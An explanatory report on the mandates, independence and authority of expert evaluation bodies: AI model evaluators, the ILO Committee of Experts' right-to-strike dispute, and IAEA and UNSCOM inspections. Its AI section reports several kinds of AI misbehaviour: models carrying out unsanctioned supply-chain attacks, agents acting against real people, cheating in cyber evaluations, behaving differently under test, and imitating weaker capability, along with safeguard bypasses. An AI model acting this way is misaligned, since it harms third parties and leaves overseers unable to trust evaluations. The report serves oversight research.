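# Independent Expert Evaluation Bodies for AI: Their Mandates, Independence and Authority

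## What expert evaluation bodies do, and what makes them independent

Expert evaluation bodies are committees, institutes and organisations whose members judge, on technical grounds, whether somebody else has kept a commitment or met a standard. States have set them up to check on labour law, weapons programmes and greenhouse gas emissions, and investors rely on company auditors, a commercial kind. Since late 2023, a newer group has emerged that tests the AI models of a handful of firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These evaluators report their findings to the public, to a government or only to the firm itself. Whether a report changes anything depends only partly on the quality of the testing.

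OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own simulations, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will later install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both results can be true because they come from different settings. AISI tests by voluntary agreement, so it could publish its findings but could not delay the model or make OpenAI change it.

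Three months earlier, an arguably less serious finding had led a company to withdraw a product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way round its safeguards, the US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also records. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that the bypass mattered much, saying its staff got the same demonstration of an attack from every other model they tried, including far weaker ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Amazon's researchers had no formal role in checking Anthropic, but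 their finding happened to reach a government that could impose export controls. AISI, which had an agreed role in testing OpenAI's models, could only publish its findings.

### The terms

An *expert body* is a committee, institute or organisation whose members judge compliance or performance on technical grounds. The *reviewed party* is the state or firm whose conduct or system the body examines. A *mandate* is the formal statement of what the body may examine, how it may do so, and what it may conclude. *Authority* is the extent to which others treat the body's findings as settling a question, whether or not the law obliges them to. A body can have a broad mandate and very little authority, or the reverse.

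An *evaluation* tests or assesses an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An *audit* uses non-public information to check a firm's claims and practices against a stated standard. AISI's finding about Astra came from an evaluation; an auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its own rules in releasing a model that behaves that way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a narrower term, *verification*, for confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a firm used to train a model.

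### Independence on paper and in practice

*Formal independence* is the protection an evaluation body gets from the rules on appointment, removal, funding and publication. *Independence in practice* is its ability to reach and publish an unwelcome finding without losing access, money or position. The two can differ widely, and reading the rules alone will not reveal the difference.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out three practical conditions for independence. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and report the result, they must be able to run the tests and repeat them, and their institution must last long enough to continue the work. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another, for instance if it publishes freely but relies on computing credits that a provider can withdraw.

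Kenya's AI Safety Institute is a fair example of formal standing without practical independence. It belongs to the same ten-member international network as the British and American institutes. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and they are among the report's authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main tests, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. The example is also imperfect because membership of a network is not the same as legal protection. Still, an institute that depends on others to run the model will struggle to produce a result that they do not want.

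### Six questions to ask of any expert body

1. Who sets the mandate, and who can change it? A developer that negotiates the scope of a test can keep the awkward subject out of it. Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of an evaluation (what counts as harm, which scores to use) and contributing tasks under rules that somebody else wrote. Only the rule-setter can decide to look where the reviewed party would rather nobody looked. And whoever can amend the mandate can narrow the next review after a bad one.

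2. Who appoints the experts, and who can remove them? People who owe their post to the reviewed party have a reason to please it. In AI the pool is also tiny. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, from the head of a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private evaluators ("independent verification organisations"). METR, a prominent testing non-profit, has disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

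3. Who pays? Fees are only part of it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on their products, and by its own admission this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026 to supply embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products, NPR reports.

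4. What may the body see, and for how long? An evaluator cannot report on what it had no chance to examine. Time belongs here as much as documents do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra before release and got four, and it cut the scope of its work. The voluntary standard it follows, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

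5. Who controls publication? Developers tend to grant deep access by private contract, on terms that outsiders rarely learn. A contract may include a redaction right, which lets the reviewed party remove certain information from a report before it appears. Some cuts are proper, since nobody should print instructions for a weapon, and a firm should be able to correct errors of fact. Readers, though, cannot tell a necessary cut from a convenient one. In the Fable 5 affair, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing institute, tried out the old and new safeguards, and it was Anthropic that told the public they had judged them "extraordinarily strong".

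6. What follows an adverse finding? The answer may be nothing, a published report, a duty to respond, or the withdrawal of a product. A serious consequence gives the reviewed party a reason to take the body seriously. It also gives that party a reason to fight over scope, appointments, access and wording, so a body that gains the power to hurt should expect more pressure on its independence.

### How authority grows and shrinks

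An evaluation body's authority grows most visibly through formal amendment, when those who wrote its mandate rewrite it. Reaching agreement takes time, but afterwards critics can't easily claim that the body invented its own powers.

A body can also widen its mandate gradually, without a vote. It interprets the mandate a little more broadly than before, publishes a finding on that basis and, if no one objects, cites that finding the next year. The Committee of Experts of the International Labour Organization developed its position on the right to strike this way. A mandate widened like this depends on other people's acceptance, which they can withdraw.

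Courts and regulators strengthen an evaluation body when they rely on its findings, because they would then have to explain why they ignored a later finding. Legislators can arrange for this reliance in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to hire an independent auditor every year.

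Brundage and colleagues point out that in many industries, rigorous outside scrutiny began only after a major disaster. In AI, it was after a run of less severe incidents in 2026, in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their makers had not expected, that Anthropic and OpenAI said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. Executives of six companies later signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. These promises are voluntary, and the companies can reinterpret them once attention moves elsewhere.

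Taking authority away is generally easier. A state with a veto can block a mandate outright. Letting a fixed-term mandate expire is even easier, because the body's opponents need only withhold their agreement to renew it. A budget cut leaves the mandate unchanged but removes the people who would carry it out.

Refusal of access has a similar effect, and it is most dangerous to evaluators who test by invitation. The possibility of refusal may be enough to influence them. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, which described how people who depend on industry's resources come under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. An observer of a body under this pressure would see good relations and no refusals, and might wrongly conclude that it was working well.

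A reviewed party can also accept a body's right to examine it but dispute the body's competence to interpret what it finds. Anthropic's reply over Fable 5 was partly such a challenge. The company accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it exposed any special danger. An expert body can also undermine its own claim to competence. In 2026 AISI, which assesses others' safety practices, disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

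When a rival body exists, the party under review can choose who reviews it. That is not always bad, since a second review can expose a poor first one. But Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement for auditors so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

### What an AI evaluation involves

In most evaluations, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the main methods:

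- automated question sets, in which a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote
- agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and must, for example, find a "flag" hidden in a target computer
- red teaming, in which specialists probe the model's abilities and try to get past its safeguards
- uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

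Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators reword their prompts, train the model further on the kind of task being tested, give it tools, or remove its safeguards. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI at that time allowed one to two weeks for its lightest, automated round, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest. SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than AISI allowed for its lightest round.

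Testing a public product from outside misses a good deal. Brundage and colleagues give four reasons why non-public information will matter more over time. Firms may use their most dangerous systems only internally or offer them only to selected customers. They withhold some details of risks and safeguards so that criminals cannot exploit them. When a system combines several interacting models, its final output reveals less about how it was produced. And more capable systems may give deceptive answers or deliberately perform below their ability. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, even evaluators with privileged access have mostly worked without seeing developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a firm's internal safeguards are sufficient.

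### What an evaluator can certify

Even with full access, evaluators can show that a danger exists far more easily than they can show that it does not. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. This proved that the safeguards could be bypassed, but if the investigators had failed a hundred times, other attempts might still have succeeded.

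*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes this asymmetry. A test sorts models into groups, and the evaluator cannot tell apart two models in the same group. The evaluator can certify that two models differ if they fall into different groups, but if they fall into the same one, the evaluator learns only that this test did not separate them. A model that draws finer distinctions than the evaluator can also act as though it drew coarser ones, and researchers have already trained models to imitate the capability profile of a weaker model. Harder questions demand more of the model but do not help the evaluator tell a model that is imitating a weaker one from a model that is actually weaker.

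This matters more because some models behave differently when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour, while introducing the thought that it was under evaluation reduced it. This causal evidence is stronger than the more common observation that models sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. A clean result may therefore show little more than how the model behaves during testing.

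Cheating can also distort results. AISI defines it as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, with a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless someone reads the records of what the model did, a high score can overstate its skill, just as poor elicitation can lead evaluators to understate it.

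Shared methods are still at an early stage. The international network of government institutes, now called NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's propensity to behave in certain ways. The Astra finding concerned an agent's propensity and the Fable 5 dispute concerned safeguards, so the guide would not have settled either. There was also no agreed scale for how severe a safeguard bypass was, and Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

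Evaluation still has value despite these problems. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that the results are among the best evidence available on the safety of AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. But the problems do limit what an evaluator can honestly certify. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. They also want every audit conclusion to expire once its assumptions fail, because changes to a model or the software around it can make a sound finding misleading within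 days or weeks.

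## The ILO Committee of Experts and the right to strike, 1926–2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has had independent experts checking on its member states since 1926. For decades these experts told governments that a 1948 treaty protects the right to strike, although its text does not mention strikes. Employers' organisations replied that the experts had no power to read the treaty that way, and in 2012 the dispute halted part of the ILO's review system. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, agreed with the experts' reading by ten votes to four in its advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (21 May 2026). The court did not rule on whether the experts had been entitled to develop that reading, because the ILO had removed that question from its request.

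### The experts and the delegates who use their findings

Governments, employers and workers all have seats in the ILO. Its Conference adopts conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. Its executive, the Governing Body, has 56 regular members: 28 from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. The Governing Body appoints the Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations, which currently has 20 members, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates.

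The experts work from the reports that states must submit periodically on the conventions and from documents that unions and employers' associations send in. They issue an "observation" when they find a serious failing and a "direct request" when they have a technical question or need more information. Their annual report also includes a General Survey, which compares law and practice across the member states.

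The experts' findings then go to the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, a separate body of government, employer and worker delegates that meets during the Conference. It picks a list of cases from the experts' observations, debates them and reports to the full Conference. So the experts decide what they write, but they need the delegates, including the employers, to discuss their findings.

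The experts review states and address no observations to companies. But an observation that a country's strike law is too strict matters a good deal to companies there, and the employers' members said in 1990 that the issue "touched directly on employers' interests". Employers also hold a quarter of the seats on the body that appoints the experts.

### How the reading grew

Convention No. 87 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes" (Article 3). It defines an organisation as one "for furthering and defending the interests of workers or of employers" (Article 10), and it forbids national law from impairing these guarantees (Article 8).

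The drafting history gave the experts little support. The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group* (2023), which includes a background report by the secretariat, says that officials asked governments in 1948 about strikes by public servants. They concluded from the replies that the convention concerned freedom of association, not the right to strike, and left the subject out. In 1956 the Governing Body declined to add questions about public employees' strikes to states' reporting form because it believed the convention did not cover the right to strike.

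Three years later the experts began to move the other way. The wording of their successive reports shows how gradually they did it:

- In 1959 they saw "a possibility" that a ban on strikes "may run counter to" the convention.
- In 1973 they called a general ban a "considerable restriction" on unions' opportunities to defend their members.
- In 1983 they found a general ban "not compatible with the principles of freedom of association".
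- In 1992 they wrote that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes".
- In 1994 they gave the right to strike its own chapter, called it an "intrinsic corollary" of the right to organise, and set out which restrictions on it were acceptable.

States did not vote for any of these steps, whereas they have widened the mandates of weapons inspectors by formal decision. When employers pointed to the drafting history, the experts answered in 2012 that other evidence could outweigh it, including "the subsequent practice over a period of 52 years". That period began around the time of the experts' own first survey, so part of the case for their reading seems to have been that ILO bodies had repeated it for so long.

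Other ILO bodies also recognised a right to strike. The Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints about violations of union rights, had called it an essential element of those rights in 1952, in a case about Jamaica. For some time the committee held that Convention No. 87 did not deal with the right to strike, but in 1977 it too linked the right to Article 3. Five Commissions of Inquiry, which the Governing Body appoints to examine formal complaints against states, have taken the same view since 1971. The labour scholar Janice Bellace, whom the ILO quotes, credits the Committee on Freedom of Association, not the experts, with the leading role. A third of that committee's members come from the employers' group, which weakens the claim that 20 lawyers invented the right by themselves. The employers answered in 1991 that agreement among ILO bodies could not replace the ordinary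 rules for reading treaties. An American employer member added that the Committee on Freedom of Association bases its decisions on general principles, so they could not establish what Convention No. 87 requires.

### The dispute over competence

Objections go back to at least 1953, when the employers' spokesman on the Committee on Freedom of Association denied that any international instrument regulated the right to strike. In 1986 the East German government's delegate also objected, complaining that states could not know, when they ratified a convention, how the experts would later interpret it, and that this would deter others from ratifying. From 1989 the employers objected persistently, disputing the experts' authority as well as their conclusion about the right to strike.

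By 1990 the experts were claiming that their interpretations of conventions should be considered valid and generally recognised unless the International Court of Justice had contradicted them. This gave employers grounds to object, since they took it to mean that expert opinions were binding until a court corrected them. Even the Nordic governments, which were not hostile to trade unions, thought in 1991 that the experts had perhaps gone too far in suggesting that a government that disagreed would have to go to the Court.

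The employers' argument on competence is that the Committee's job is technical and its detailed rules on strikes have no legal basis. They cite the report that led to the Committee's creation, which stated that it would have no judicial capacity and no competence to interpret conventions, and Article 37 of the ILO's constitution, which assigns binding interpretation to the International Court of Justice. In their view, the Governing Body could not have changed this by adjusting the experts' terms of reference, because that would have required a constitutional amendment. In 2014 the International Organisation of Employers claimed that the experts found restrictions on strikes incompatible with the convention in 90 to 98 per cent of the cases they looked at. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a body that issues observations when it sees a serious problem will comment most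 on laws it finds deficient.

The workers' group replies that any body supervising a convention has to interpret it, and may do so until the Court gives a binding answer. The need to interpret is hard to dispute, because nobody can judge whether a law breaks a rule without deciding what the rule requires. The employers have a stronger case when they object to how far the experts went. The word "activities" readily supports the conclusion that a total ban on strikes would leave a union with little means of defending its members. It offers much less support for rules on which public servants may strike and which services count as essential, and a state that ratified the text in the 1950s could not have foreseen those rules.

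The ILO's members could have settled the question of the right to strike in a new instrument. In 1991 the Governing Body considered putting such a standard before the Conference, and decided against it.

### The breakdown of 2012 and the disclaimer

The experts' General Survey of 2012 reaffirmed that the right to strike derives from Convention No. 87. At that year's Conference, the employers refused to accept any list of cases that included the experts' interpretation of the right to strike, and the workers would not accept a list on those terms. As a result, for the first time in its history, the Conference Committee finished its session without discussing any cases of non-compliance, including those about other conventions.

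The ILO's chronology mentions no attempt to cut the experts' budget or to remove any of them. The employers did not need to do either, because rules on appointment and tenure protect the people who write a report but cannot ensure that anyone discusses it.

The employers also wanted the experts' report to carry a disclaimer stating that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved its views and that these were neither legally authoritative nor binding. The experts refused at their meeting of November and December 2012. They wrote that monitoring a convention "logically and inevitably requires an assessment", which involves some interpretation, and that a disclaimer would interfere "in important respects" with their independence. In 2013 the employers obtained a disclaimer from the Conference Committee instead. The committee added a note to each of its conclusions on Convention No. 87, stating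 that it had not addressed the right to strike because employers did not agree that the convention recognised one.

At the end of 2013 the experts wrote a statement of their own mandate, which has since become a standard paragraph of their reports. They describe their opinions as "non-binding, being intended to guide the actions of national authorities". They attribute the opinions' persuasive value to the legitimacy and rationality of their work, which they say rests on the members' "impartiality, experience and expertise". They add that their views have been incorporated into national legislation, international instruments and court decisions.

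In 1990 the experts had wanted their readings to stand unless the Court overturned them. The paragraph retreats from that position, but only on legal force. It still says that the Committee "must determine the legal scope, content and meaning" of conventions, which is the power the employers deny it has. The experts seem to have done well to give up a claim they could not enforce and keep the one their daily work depends on.

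It did not end the deadlock. In 2014 the Conference Committee failed to adopt conclusions in 19 cases. Employers and workers reached a truce in February 2015 with a joint statement acknowledging that the ILO's members recognise a right to take industrial action. The statement did not say whether Convention No. 87 protects that right. The government group went further, saying that the right to strike is linked to freedom of association, though it is not absolute and is subject to national regulation. The next month the Governing Body set aside the idea of going to court for the time being. It also asked the chairs of the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association to report jointly on possible improvements to the supervisory procedures, which led to the ILO's *The Standards Initiative*.

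Under the truce, the Conference Committee has almost entirely avoided the right to strike in its conclusions. The experts have continued to comment on it, and in the two years up to 2023 they addressed 75 observations to states about how workers may exercise the right.

### The request to the Court

In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and 36 governments backed the request. Employers instead wanted the Conference to negotiate a protocol to the convention, which would have returned the matter to a forum where they had a vote. They presented this as the legitimate way to settle a question on which national systems differ widely. The workers' spokesperson answered that decades of talk had produced no consensus and that somebody has to decide when positions are mutually exclusive.

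In their letter, the workers asked whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. They also asked whether the experts were competent to find that right in the convention and, if so, whether they could also specify its scope, its limits and the conditions for its legitimate exercise. The draft resolution that the secretariat circulated included the second question, but the text that the Governing Body adopted on 10 November 2023 did not. Some participants later urged the International Court of Justice to consider the wider dispute. The Court declined, reasoning that it would be substituting its own judgement for that of the body that had asked for the opinion.

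At the hearings in October 2025, the two sides disagreed about what a negative answer would mean. The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* quotes Harold Koh, counsel for the International Trade Union Confederation, warning that employers would then contest the right to strike country by country, starting where courts were compliant. Rita Yip, for the employers, called such arguments "inflammatory and alarmist", saying that national laws protect the right in any case.

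Most states that took part supported the workers' reading. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) lists 21 of them in favour and six against. The 21 include the United States, which has not ratified the convention and withdrew its written submissions in September 2025, a month before the hearings.

### What weight the Court gave to expert findings

The Court applied the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the main rule (Article 31), a court looks at the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose. It also considers later practice that shows the parties agree on the meaning, and other relevant rules of international law. Under Article 32, a court may use supplementary means, including the drafting history, to confirm that reading or to settle the meaning when the main rule leaves it obscure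 or absurd.

The International Court of Justice held that a strike can be one of a union's "activities" in the ordinary meaning of the word, and that nothing in the convention excludes it. It also held that decades of findings by ILO bodies did not in themselves amount to practice by the parties. Such findings matter as practice only if states respond to them and the responses show agreement. Otherwise, an expert body could change states' obligations by repeating its findings. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but a number had challenged it, and those objections were enough to rule out agreement.

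The Court did, however, consider the findings as supplementary means of interpretation, relying on its 2010 judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo). In that case it had said that it was in no way obliged to follow the UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but that it "should ascribe great weight" to that reading because states had set up the independent Committee specifically to supervise the treaty. Its reasons were clarity, consistency and legal security, both for the people who hold the rights and for the states that owe the duties.

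In 2026 the Court acknowledged that the ILO's supervisory bodies differ from the expert bodies it had dealt with before. But because they perform a similar function, the Court "may" also give their pronouncements great weight, again without having to follow them. "May" is a little weaker than the "should" of *Diallo*. The weight applies to the supervisory bodies collectively, which had converged on one position over several decades. It is unclear how much weight the Court would give the Committee of Experts alone.

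On the face of the opinion, the great weight the Court gave the experts' findings made little difference. The Court had already reached its conclusion under the main rule, and it used the findings, along with the majority practice of states and several regional human rights treaties, to confirm it. It found the drafting history inconclusive.

The experts' routine correspondence may have mattered more. The Court took two UN covenants of 1966 as evidence of how the parties to Convention No. 87 understand it. Both covenants refer to the convention, and one expressly protects the right to strike. Four parties to the convention had joined neither covenant, so the Court looked elsewhere for their views. It found two of them in replies to the Committee of Experts. The Comoros, asked about its strike legislation, had answered that its labour code recognises the right. Kiribati had reported amending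 its law after the experts asked it to. Saint Lucia had never objected to the experts' reading, and the Court counted that too. A labour ministry's reply to a direct request, or its silence about the experts' reading for 40 years, may therefore be evidence of what the treaty means.

The experts' gradual interpretation probably gained lasting authority because most states went along with it, a few adjusted their laws, and other courts began to cite it. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has taken the ILO's interpretation of Convention No. 87 into account in its own strike cases. By the time the question reached the International Court of Justice, the experts' view was part of the material any court would use. The weakness of this method is that a few governments, by objecting openly, could keep the reading out of the strongest legal category, where agreement among the parties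 counts as an authentic guide to the treaty's meaning.

### What the opinion left open

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud dissented. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, Tomka argued that the convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations but not any particular form of economic action. Xue described the opinion as "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" and thought the Court should have kept to the text and the drafting history. Her criticism applies at least as much to the experts' method as to the Court's.

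The majority added that it had determined nothing about the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. Mondaq's *International Court Confirms A “Right To Strike” But Leaves Open Key Questions* lists some of the unresolved issues: who may strike, whether political or solidarity strikes count, and which authority sets the limits. Most of the experts' detailed rules concern these issues, so employers can now concede that the right exists and still contest nearly every observation about its exercise. Wolters Kluwer concludes that the opinion legitimises the supervisory bodies' interpretative practice. That seems too strong, because the ILO had withdrawn the question of the experts' competence and the Court refused to reopen it. A court can agree with the experts' reading, and even give it great weight, without deciding that they had the power to impose it.

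Advisory opinions are not binding, but lawyers expect national courts to use this one. The labour law scholar Paul van der Heijden, quoted in PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers right to strike is protected*, called it "important when you go to court". Bogg (2026), a labour law professor who has also acted for a trade union, considered it historic in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*. Neither assessment is evidence that governments will change their laws. The International Trade Union Confederation, a party to the dispute, counted 131 countries that restricted or banned strikes in 2025, or 87 per cent of those it surveyed. This was its highest figure since it began monitoring, and came 66 years after the experts' first survey on the subject.

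The ILO expects its Governing Body to consider the opinion next, at its November 2026 session. The Governing Body's 14 employer members will take part, and the Conference Committee will still need the employers' group to agree to its list of cases.

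## Weapons inspectors: mandates widened, vetoed and replaced

The ILO's experts expanded their role by repeating an interpretation of a treaty until most states went along with it. Weapons inspectors have less scope to do this because they need physical access to sites, and those who control a site can ask which agreement obliges them to grant it. Inspectors' powers have therefore changed mostly through formal decisions, such as a new protocol, a Security Council resolution or a conference vote. A formal decision leaves little doubt about who granted a power, though there may be considerable doubt about whether they were entitled to grant it. It also gives opponents a specific text to veto, decline or let lapse.

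### What Iraq hid from the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Countries without nuclear arms that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board of 35 governments can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

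Iraq had signed such an agreement. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme elsewhere on the site and at other places. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it much wider rights in Iraq. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that the agency's inspectors found that Iraq had made and bought uranium compounds, worked on several stages of enrichment, and begun design and experimental work on a weapon. The programme was very well funded and aimed at a small arsenal, though the inspectors saw no sign that it had produced a bomb.

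The inspectors of the 1980s checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and for the declared material it largely was. Routine inspections gave them little means of finding out whether it was complete, so they could have missed undeclared material without being careless or under anyone's control.

The IAEA could fix some of this under the agreements it already had. For other measures, according to an IAEA text that Iran Watch reproduces, it needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol to supply it. A state that accepts the protocol gives inspectors several things they did not have before:

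- *A fuller declaration.* The state must report on all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment among the additions.
- *Access beyond declared sites.* Inspectors can ask to visit "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" on 24 hours' notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. For certain inspections of declared facilities the notice falls to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.
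- *Samples from undeclared places.* Particles of uranium cling to walls and soil, and their composition can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone.
- *Easier travel.* A simpler procedure for approving inspectors, together with multiple-entry visas, makes it harder for a state to delay a visit through paperwork.

Under its new rights, the IAEA must still have a purpose for visiting an undeclared place, such as checking for undeclared activity or resolving a question about the state's declaration. The state may also arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons.

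A larger limit is that the protocol binds only the states that accept it. The board had no power to amend agreements that states had already signed, so it approved a model, and each state decides whether to conclude its own protocol. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires these individual protocols to contain all of the model's measures, so a state can refuse the protocol but cannot accept the paperwork without the short-notice visits. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. A government with a secret programme has the strongest reason to decline, though states that decline are not necessarily hiding anything. Brazil and Egypt stayed out for decades and gave political reasons.

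Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and observed it until 2006 without ratifying it. It applied the protocol again from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, and stopped in February 2021. Proposed AI inspectorates modelled on the IAEA would have the same difficulty getting and keeping states' consent.

### Iran's refusal of access in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its basic safeguards agreement. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* attributes the finding to Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law passed by its parliament.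 The official grounds were safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

Inspectors have since visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged facilities until Iran's conditions were met and the war had definitively ended.

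Iran's position is partly reasonable. Bombed nuclear plants are dangerous, and its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access "materially impossible". The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. In its November report, it suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Iran has refused to send updated reports on its nuclear material. An official can write at least a partial report without entering a damaged building. The first finding of non-compliance came before the attacks, so they can't explain it. An act of parliament doesn't release Iran from its safeguards agreement either, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking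 a treaty. Iran's foreign ministry says the country is still meeting its obligations.

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency says it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it cannot check. In November 2026 it could only report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", because it had not seen the material for over a year. The report did not accuse Iran of diverting any.

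In June 2026 the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September it used its strongest procedure and voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board's last referral of Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. This time Russia and China voted against it and joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Either can veto any further step by the Council. The consequences of a referral depend on relations among governments, which the agency does not control.

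Gharibabadi also suspected that the agency wanted to inspect the sites to measure how well American weapons had worked. La Nouvelle Tribune does not report that he offered any evidence for this. But Iraq made a comparable accusation against the weapons inspectors there in the 1990s, and there was a good deal of truth in it.

### UNSCOM and its borrowed staff

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) under resolution 687, which imposed ceasefire terms on Iraq in April 1991. UNSCOM was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq had to grant immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle. It accepted these terms after losing a war, and a state would be unlikely to accept them voluntarily.

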